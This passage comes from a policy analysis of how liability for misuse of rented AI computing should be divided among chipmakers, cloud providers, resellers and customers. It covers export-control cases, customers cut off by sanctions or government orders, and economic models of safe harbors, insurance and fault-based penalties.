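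Business customers could do the checking themselves. After the order, Greenberg Traurig suggested that companies consider controls based on users' nationality. Employers would have to sort their staff by citizenship, and Legion's Canadian employees might lose a tool that their American colleagues kept. Voluntary checks seem reasonable for a company that badly needs uninterrupted access, but it seems unreasonable to collect everyone's citizenship documents in case of another such order, especially when the government can avoid the problem by writing a narrower order or allowing more time.

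### Protections for customers

Lawful customers have few rights when a provider cuts them off because of sanctions or a government order.

| Protection | Nayara and Microsoft | Claude users | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None, by Nayara's account | None | Some contracts promise it for ordinary violations, with exceptions for urgent cases |
| Reasons | EU sanctions | A public statement from Anthropic the same day | An EU duty that covers illegal content and breaches of terms |
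| Time to move data | None before service returned | Little needed, since accounts stayed open | EU rules for customers who switch providers |
| Appeal | A court filing | A lawsuit against the government | Courts, but rarely a fast independent review |
| Continuity of essential services | No special arrangement | Early return of Mythos 5 for approved organizations | Planning duties for EU banks; promises in some government contracts |
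| Compensation | None announced | Reported refunds for some subscribers | Contracts often exclude or cap it |

Giving customers time to move their data would be a small burden on providers. Microsoft could have suspended new purchases while letting Nayara's staff download their old mail. European Commission guidance supports this approach by telling companies that hold frozen assets to avoid "disproportionate prejudice" to the listed owner, though it does not clearly cover mailboxes. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, generally gives cloud customers in the EU at least thirty days to retrieve their data after switching providers. It came too late for Nayara, which is in India rather than the EU, and it does not clearly cover customers whose provider cuts them off.

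Notice is riskier when the customer may be doing harm. Two weeks' warning would have let the invented Singapore company complete almost a quarter of its sixty-day rental. But Microsoft suspended Nayara because of its ownership and business, not anything it did with its email, so a short delay would have done little harm. Commerce's November chip rule allowed existing customers ninety days. The government can argue that a hacking tool is more urgent. That argument would be strong if Fable 5 were uniquely dangerous, but weaker if older public models could do the same things.

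The Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons does not fit either case, because the customers were cut off over their owner or nationality. In the United States, Anthropic's customers had to rely on Anthropic and the press for an explanation, because Commerce had written only to the company. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks criticized the government for making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

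Neither court challenge produced a ruling that other customers can use. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. A faster remedy would be to let a provider ask the regulator whether it may keep serving a customer, and to protect the provider from penalties until the regulator answers. Some sanctioned companies would keep their email for a few extra weeks, but regulators could exclude weapons makers and customers suspected of active abuse.

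Governments have paid more attention to the continuity of cloud services since a dispute over the International Criminal Court's email. According to Lawfare, the Associated Press reported in 2025 that Microsoft had blocked the chief prosecutor's account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court. In April 2025, Microsoft had promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to include that commitment in its contracts with European governments. The promise does not help an Indian refiner such as Nayara. EU law also requires banks to have plans for leaving a cloud provider they depend on, but it does not oblige the provider to keep serving them.

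Compensation is the hardest protection to get. EU sanctions law generally bars a company on the sanctions list from collecting damages for a contract that the sanctions disrupted, although an Indian court or arbitrator might not apply that bar. American courts have rarely made the government pay for business lost to export controls. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded between June 9 and 14 and canceled by June 20. Those refunds would not cover the wages a small company had paid its engineers to rewrite its software for Fable 5.

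## Comparing the cases: which division of liability works, and when

When a tenant misuses rented equipment, the law can leave the suppliers alone, make them pay for the harm, or punish them for not checking their customers. Courts and governments tried all three approaches in the eight cases, with very different effects on lawful customers.

| Case | Who was responsible | Standard | What the supplier could see | Penalty | Effect on lawful customers |
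|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | Whoever exports or transfers the chips, including data center operators | Knowledge, including willful avoidance of the facts | Direct customers and chip-hours, often not a reseller's customers | Fine of up to twice the transaction, prison if willful, possible loss of US chips | Providers may refuse anyone with a Chinese parent |
| Nvidia and Megaspeed | No public charges by December 1, 2026 | Strict for an exporter, otherwise mostly knowledge | Large orders and the direct partner, not the tenants | Megaspeed blacklisted, nothing for Nvidia | Nvidia's reported 51 percent rule excludes some lawful buyers |
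| Commerce's 2024 proposal | US cloud companies, for their foreign resellers' checks | Partly knowledge, partly unclear | The reseller's procedures, not its customers' names | Fines or prison, but never in force | A dropped reseller's customers would have lost service |
| Storm-2139 | Alleged thieves and users; account holders by contract | Deliberate misuse; contract terms | Prompts and spending | Websites seized, no reported damages | Some may have paid for stolen use |
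| Cox v. Sony | Subscribers, not Cox | Intent that customers infringe | The account, not the person using it | $1 billion verdict overturned | Less reason to disconnect households on weak evidence |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts that learn of illegal content and do not act | Knowledge | Stored content, unless the tenant encrypts it | Damages, if national law allows them | A right to reasons, but not to a warning |
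| HSBC and BNP Paribas | The banks | Willful failure to check; deliberate sanctions violations | Payment messages, some of them altered | $1.9 billion and $8.97 billion | Many small foreign banks lost accounts, partly because checks cost too much |
| Nayara and Claude | Nobody | A sanctions ban; a direct government order | Nayara's owners, but not Claude users' nationality | Only threatened | Nayara lost email for days, and all users lost two models for nearly 19 days |

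Anyone who sues a supplier in an ordinary court usually has to prove what the supplier knew or intended. The record companies lost because they could not show that Cox intended its subscribers to infringe. HSBC's prosecutors had an easier task because the bank's failure to check was itself the crime. Export law falls in between, because the November rule requires knowledge for liability but also directs data centers to investigate their customers.

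This difference is central to the argument over Nvidia. In *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, Geraghty (2026) argues that the law required the company to know its buyers, which Jensen Huang's supporters dispute. He is right insofar as exporters are strictly liable for sales to Chinese-owned companies, but a seller can generally trust its customer if there are no red flags. The main question is how suspicious Megaspeed looked before Nvidia stopped selling to it.

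Private lawsuits and government penalties also differ in who receives the money. A system that relies only on fines may prevent misuse well, but it pays nothing to victims such as the hospitals.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

Much of the economics of liability starts from Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, credits it with the framework and language of the modern debate, including the term "cheapest cost avoider". Calabresi wanted to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on whoever could have avoided it for the least money. For the Mexican developers with the $82,000 bill, that was probably Google, which could have set a low default spending limit for every small account at once.

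A court can also compare the costs itself. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Under the strict liability test that Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed, the court would instead ask which party was better placed to weigh those costs and act on the result. It would leave the loss with that party, without having to decide how much checking was enough.

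Calabresi's approach works well when one company has both the information and the control. In the invented case, the reseller had more information and the cloud provider had more control. The approach could still make the provider liable, since the provider could pay the reseller for better checks. But the provider would need a way to tell whether the reseller was carrying them out.

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not commit the misconduct or mainly benefit from it, but might have prevented it. He set four conditions:

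- Ordinary penalties cannot deter serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop it.
- The gatekeeper can stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The military supplier behind the Singapore company easily meets the first condition, because it is beyond the practical reach of the hospitals' courts. The cloud provider meets the second if it earns rent from the tenant and bears none of the harm. Whether the third is met depends on the kind of misuse. Few companies can supply 1,024 advanced chips, so a provider's refusal matters, though the tenant might still find smuggled chips, whereas a hacker who needs one cheap server can find another provider in minutes. The fourth condition is the hardest for a provider to meet if it sells through resellers.

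Similar arguments arose over computer viruses. Cato Institute's *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* argues that immunity for internet providers is hard to defend when they help spread malicious code. The Mercatus Center prefers informal enforcement, in which networks stop exchanging traffic with one that ignores security problems, because it argues that network operators can adapt faster than courts. It notes that operators began notifying infected customers when attackers changed their methods. Speed is an advantage, but cutting off a whole network also hurts its lawful customers, and nobody compensates the victims. Funnull was still acquiring addresses from American cloud companies months after researchers publicized its conduct.

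### Why providers refuse too many customers

*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* (Hamdani, 2002) explains why intermediaries often take the wrong amount of care even when they must pay for all the harm their customers cause. A web host that removes a lawful photograph avoids a possible penalty, while its customer loses the photograph. The host therefore gives too much weight to the penalty and too little to the customer's loss.

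Hamdani's example, put in dollars, is a website whose photographs are worth $200 each. One in ten infringes copyright, and each infringement brings a $1,000 penalty. A moderate filter catches half of the infringing photographs. An aggressive filter catches 60 percent but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones. Each filter costs $20 per photograph.

If the website's owner pays the penalties, it prefers the moderate filter, which leaves an average value of $120 per photograph, compared with $110 for the aggressive one. A host that earns a flat fee ignores the lost photographs and compares only its own costs. These are $70 with the moderate filter and $60 with the aggressive one, so it chooses the aggressive filter.

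Hamdani argues that lower penalties can solve the problem when the host shares in the customer's revenue. With a 10 percent share and a penalty below $200, the host would prefer the moderate filter to the aggressive one. But the calculation leaves out the option of not filtering at all. The host would do even better with no filter, because it pays the whole $20 for the filter and gets only a tenth of the benefit. A penalty of $100 would work if the customer also paid nine-tenths of the filtering cost.

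Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so they lose income when they cut off a tenant, just as Cox did when it disconnected a subscriber. This should make them reluctant to do so. But when chips are scarce, a provider can replace a customer as easily as Nvidia can, while a tenant that is cut off may lose months of work.

Competition helps somewhat, since customers may leave a provider that cuts people off too readily, but Hamdani notes two limits. First, customers choose a provider mainly for price and quality, and often cannot tell how strict it will be. Second, a provider known for lax checks attracts criminals, which raises its legal costs and then its prices.

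### A model of one customer

The size of a penalty can change a provider's decision. Suppose a customer would bring a cloud provider $40,000 in profit before accounting for legal risks and checks, but has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing the service and causing $20 million of harm. The provider can halve that chance by running checks that cost $5,000.

Without checks, the expected harm is 0.001 × $20 million = $20,000. With checks, the harm and the checks together cost

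0.0005 × $20 million + $5,000 = $15,000.

So the checks are worth doing. The customer is also worth serving, because the profit exceeds $15,000 even without counting the customer's gains. The provider's choice depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Provider's expected cost without checks | With checks | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $100 million fine | $100,000 | $55,000 | Refuses the customer |
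| Strict liability, fine equal to the harm | $20,000 | $15,000 | Checks and serves |
| Fine equal to the harm, with a safe harbor for checking | $20,000 | $5,000 | Checks and serves |
| Liability only for actual knowledge | $0 | At least $5,000 | Serves without checking |

Under strict liability, the provider checks and serves this customer if the fine is between $10 million and $70 million. Below that range the checks cost more than they save, and above it the customer is unprofitable.

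A $100 million fine is not always excessive, though. If officials catch only one violation in five, the provider's expected cost is the same as if they caught every violation and fined it $20 million each time. A government that rarely catches violations therefore needs larger fines. But providers have to guess their chance of getting caught, and a provider that has just read about BNP Paribas may guess too high.

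The maximum export fine for the invented Singapore rental, about $5.9 million, depends on the rental's value, not the harm. If the fine were the only penalty and liability were strict, the provider in the model would skip the checks, because they would cost $5,000 and save $2,950. Losing access to American chips is a far larger threat. If that loss would cost the provider $500 million, even a checked customer would have an expected cost of $255,000, and the provider would refuse the rental.

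Because the November rule requires knowledge, an honest provider should face neither penalty. But a provider that expects officials to decide in hindsight that it had knowledge will act partly as if liability were strict.

The model's 0.1 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody has good data on how often tenants misuse AI computing. The model also treats all customers alike, although real checks reveal that some are riskier than others. A provider that ran these checks could refuse the few suspicious customers and serve the rest with less risk.

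### The reseller that cannot pay

Now suppose that a reseller deals with the same customer and has only $1 million in assets. It can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. The checks reduce its expected loss by

0.0005 × $1 million = $500.

It has no reason to spend $5,000 on checks that would save it $500, even though they would prevent $10,000 of expected harm to society. Doubling the fine would not give it a reason to run the checks.

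In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analyzed defendants who can't pay for the harm they cause. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care and may enter risky businesses they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost.

Shavell showed that negligence reduces this problem because taking care removes a company's liability altogether. Under strict liability, care only lowers the chance that the company has to pay. In the model, a reseller needs at least $10 million to lose before strict liability gives it a reason to check. Under negligence, $5 million is enough, because checking removes the whole 0.1 percent chance of paying. The reseller with $1 million would still skip the checks, since they would save it only $1,000.

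A cloud provider might even prefer resellers with little money, because they absorb blame that would otherwise reach the provider. *Liability and organizational choice* describes a limit to this strategy: a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, which can create more liability than the arrangement avoids. A provider would therefore gain little from such a reseller if victims or officials could still pursue the provider. Under the November rule they sometimes can, although the provider has a better defense if the reseller hid the customer from it.

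### Duties for each layer

One approach is to give each company duties that match what it controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, from the computing power to the records of what the system did. Whoever controlled a layer would be liable for failures in it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) similarly proposes shifting liability from a model's developer to later users who remove its safety features.

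For the 1,024 chips, the chipmaker might investigate its large buyers, the cloud provider might count chips and vet resellers, and the reseller might verify the tenant. Nvidia would then not have to screen every tenant in Norway. This division also fits the model, because a company that can check for $5,000 would do it instead of one that would have to spend $50,000.

US licensing already works partly like this for sales to China. The exporter vouches for the buyer, and the buyer screens its remote users. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user the license does not name, unless BIS agrees (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Because weights are easy to copy, an exporter could enforce this condition only with a lot of help from the buyer.

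The main difficulty is that misuse can cross several layers without looking wrong in any of them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work by Cobbe and others on an "accountability horizon", meaning that a company can see little of the chain beyond its own contract partners. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that no single entity controls the whole chain. It also notes that the harm occurs in particular uses of a model, but the companies that adapt models for those uses are often smaller and less capable than the developers.

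Careful drafting could solve some of this. A law could require each company to know its direct customer and keep records that an investigator can follow to the next company, so nobody would need to see the whole chain. But somebody has to enforce each duty. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that policy documents assign copyright duties along the AI chain without consistently setting consequences for companies that fail to perform them. In the documents it reviewed, no enforcement mechanism applied to the companies that deploy models.

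Layered duties seem most useful where every layer has a solvent company that officials can reach. They work badly if the crucial duty belongs to a reseller with $1 million, because the duty alone does not give it a reason to comply. The division of duties should have some flexibility, since a chipmaker can learn more than usual about a customer as large as Megaspeed.

### Safe harbors for diligent checks

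In the model, a safe harbor gives the provider the strongest reason to check, since $5,000 of checks remove a $20,000 risk. It also works with the $100 million fine, because a provider that checks no longer faces the fine and can accept many lawful customers it would otherwise refuse.

But the checks have to work. If the government accepts a form that costs $500 to complete and catches nobody, the provider will choose the form, and the expected harm will stay at $20,000. A skilled fraudster can also learn what is on the official list and prepare the right papers.

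The government can reduce this problem by judging what providers do, not only what they write, as the courts did when they denied Cox the copyright safe harbor. A similar rule for AI computing could require the provider to check a sample of its resellers' customer files. The provider would lose its protection if it ignored a specific warning, such as repeated logins from a listed military supplier.

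Someone also has to keep the list current. Hamdani compares rules written in advance with negligence standards that courts apply later. Written rules give providers more certainty, which reduces over-compliance while the technology is new. But they can be out of date by the time a case reaches court, whereas under a negligence standard a judge can consider the methods available at the time of the rental. AI monitoring is changing so quickly that a fixed list of software would be a poor choice, but a short list of questions about owners, payment and purpose should last longer.

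A safe harbor can also protect business that costs society more than it is worth. For example, a customer might bring the provider $8,000 in profit but value the service at only what it pays. Under a safe harbor, the provider would serve this customer because the required checks cost only $5,000. But the checks and the remaining harm together cost society $15,000, and a provider strictly liable for that harm would refuse the customer or charge more.

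The hospitals have the strongest complaint, since a provider that qualified for protection would owe them nothing. A compensation fund could help. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the US vaccine injury fund, which makes about 60 percent of its awards through settlements without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. In the model, a levy of $10,000 per checked customer would cover the remaining expected harm. The provider would then bear $15,000 in total, the same as under a fine equal to the harm, but without the risk of a sudden $20 million bill.

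The levy would have to vary with risk, or careful providers would subsidize careless ones. Victims may have trouble showing that an attack involved AI computing. Still, a safe harbor combined with a fund looks better for large cloud providers than strict liability with very large fines. The combination requires an agency that can tell real checks from paperwork.

Banking suggests that a promise that falls short of a safe harbor may not work. American regulators' 2016 statement on the customers of banks' customers did not guarantee protection to banks that followed it, and the number of correspondent relationships kept falling.

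### Shared liability and claims between companies

Victims could also sue any company that contributed, and the companies could then divide the cost among themselves. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* takes US law on polluted sites as a model, in which each contributor pays its share unless it proves that it should not. In practice, that law can be harsher, because courts often hold one polluter liable for the entire cleanup and leave it to recover money from the others, unless it can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

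The burden of proof matters a lot for AI computing, because the suppliers have the records. The hospitals cannot know whether the cloud provider saw logins from the military supplier. Under the ordinary rule, missing records often help the defendant. If the provider had to produce its records or pay, it would have a reason to keep good ones.

Suppose a court finds $20 million of harm and assigns half to the reseller, 30 percent to the cloud provider and 20 percent to the chipmaker. If each company owes only its own share, the hospitals collect $1 million from the reseller, $6 million from the provider and $4 million from the chipmaker, and lose the remaining $9 million.

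The court could divide that shortfall between the two solvent companies in proportion to their shares. The provider would then pay $11.4 million and the chipmaker $7.6 million. The hospitals would recover everything, but the solvent companies would pay nearly twice what the court thought they deserved.

This result is defensible where the provider chose the reseller. In the model, the reseller gains only $500 from checking, but a provider liable for the rest of the harm gains $9,500. The provider could pay the reseller the full $5,000 cost of the checks and still be $4,500 better off. Shavell supports extending liability in this way when the other party has money at stake and can control the risk.

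The reasoning is much weaker for a chipmaker that sold ordinary chips to an ordinary server maker, since it cannot easily pay or supervise a reseller it has never heard of. Shared liability is more reasonable when it covers only companies that broke a duty of their own. Under that rule, a provider that never asked who the reseller's customers were could pay for the reseller's shortfall, while a chipmaker that had no warning would pay nothing.

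This would not work if the companies used contracts to pass all the cost back to the reseller. The hospitals should be able to collect from the provider first, which would give the provider a reason to check whether its reseller can pay.

### Insurance and bonds for resellers

A government could instead require resellers to have enough insurance before they sell large amounts of AI computing. Shavell explains why they usually won't buy it voluntarily. A reseller with $1 million in assets that buys $20 million of coverage pays mostly to insure losses it would never have had to bear.

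If the law requires the coverage, the fair premium for the customer in the model is $20,000 without checks and $10,000 with them, ignoring the insurer's own costs. The reseller saves $10,000 in premiums by spending $5,000 on checks, so it runs them. The insurer can also pay the hospitals. Most US states require drivers to have liability insurance for similar reasons.

This depends on whether the insurer can see the checks. If it charges $15,000 whatever the reseller does, the reseller loses even its original $500 incentive to check and will skip the checks. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that required insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

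AI computing is moderately well suited to insurance. An insurer could inspect customer files, call a sample of customers and require the reseller to share its billing records. It would have more trouble telling whether an employee had really tried to identify a hidden parent company. Insurers also lack a long record of losses to base prices on, and one successful attack tool could produce claims from hundreds of hospitals at once. Early policies would probably be expensive or have low limits.

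Some losses may not be insurable. As Shavell notes, a contract that covers conduct against public policy may be void, so insurance might pay the hospitals but not an export fine. That division would be sensible, because fines deter a company less if it can insure against them.

A minimum asset rule or bond avoids some of the insurer's problems but can exclude good companies. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would keep out an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000. In the AI model, the reseller would need $10 million at risk under strict liability for the checks to be worthwhile, and few small resellers have that much.

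Suppose a guarantor provides a $10 million bond for 2 percent a year, or $200,000. A reseller with 200 similar customers would pay $1,000 per customer, while one with four would pay $50,000 per customer, more than the $40,000 profit. The bond would push the market toward large resellers, much as the fixed cost of checks pushed banks toward large respondents. The guarantor would also have to supervise the reseller, because the reseller would still have only $1 million of its own to lose.

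A good way to limit this burden is to require coverage only from resellers that rent out large clusters. The cloud provider would cover smaller resellers under its own policy, so a student reselling a few chips to classmates would not need a bond. The threshold should apply to a reseller's total sales as well as to its sales to each customer, or resellers would divide large rentals among several accounts.

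Insurance for victims would help too. Shavell mentions drivers who insure themselves against uninsured motorists. A hospital could similarly insure itself against cyberattacks, which would cover losses from canceled operations even if nobody found the attacker. But this insurance would do little to make the reseller more careful, and small hospitals may be unable to afford it.

### Penalties that depend on fault

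It would be unfair to punish an honest provider that relied on forged papers as harshly as HSBC or BNP Paribas were punished. A government could impose no fine for an honest mistake, a moderate fine for carelessness and a very large one for deliberate help. US export law already does something like this.

Honest providers may still fear that officials will wrongly find them guilty. Suppose that, in the model, the penalty for deliberate help is $100 million and an honest provider has run the checks. It will refuse the $40,000 customer only if it thinks officials would misjudge it more than 70 percent of the time, but it will refuse a customer worth $8,000 if it expects them to be wrong more than 6 percent of the time. When providers distrust the government, small customers therefore lose service first, even if the official penalties are fair.

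The government can deal with this by fining companies for skipped checks before any harm occurs. Suppose a check costs $5,000 and inspectors review one customer file in twenty. A fine above $100,000 for each missing check would then make skipping a check more expensive, on average, than doing it. A reseller with $1 million can pay that fine, so these smaller, more frequent fines could change its behavior when the threat of a $20 million judgment would not.

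Shavell points out that officials who regulate directly in this way need to know which precautions are worth requiring, and that a company that follows the rules still does not pay for the harm that remains. American inspectors also have no general right to enter an office in Malaysia, but regulators could adapt the banking rule on foreign records and require the American supplier to suspend a reseller that refuses to show its files.

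Inside large companies, fault is spread among many people. Barua (2026) reports in *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee* that Nvidia's board created an oversight committee in November amid the Megaspeed investigation. Such a committee could make checks more independent of the sales staff. Regulators should give a company credit for it only if the committee can stop a profitable sale, because setting up a committee is much easier than turning away the company's largest regional customer.

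### Penalties for wrongful cut-offs

All of the penalties discussed so far make it riskier to serve a customer, whereas a customer's right to compensation for a wrongful cut-off would make it riskier to refuse one. Under the $100 million fine in the model, the provider would lose $15,000 by checking and serving the customer, so a penalty for refusal would have to exceed $15,000 to change its decision.

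If the government threatened to penalize a provider both for serving a customer and for refusing to, some providers would raise prices for everyone or leave the business. If a fine is so large that it makes lawful customers unprofitable, lowering the fine or adding a safe harbor is better than adding a penalty for refusing them.

A provider also must be able to act quickly against real abuse. If it owed a start-up $1 million for a mistaken suspension, it might wait too long to stop the next hacker. Waiting can do much more harm than a short interruption, especially when the tenant is one of the few that can train a dangerous model.

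These objections are weaker against small, fixed remedies. Hamdani suggests requiring providers that remove a customer's material to tell the customer immediately, so that the customer can explain why it is lawful. In rented computing, a provider that cuts off a customer could owe it a reason, a refund for unused time, a chance to retrieve its data and a prompt review by a person. The provider would pay compensation only if it ignored clear evidence that the customer was acting lawfully. Microsoft could have offered Nayara most of these remedies without delaying any action against a hacker.

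The right remedy also depends on why the customer lost service. If the provider made a careless mistake, it should pay. If it followed a government order, making it pay would be unfair. On June 12, for example, Anthropic could not have satisfied both its customers and the Commerce Department. The government could pay part of the loss when an order turns out to be much broader than necessary. Officials would object that this might discourage them from acting in an emergency, but they could keep the bill small by writing narrower orders.
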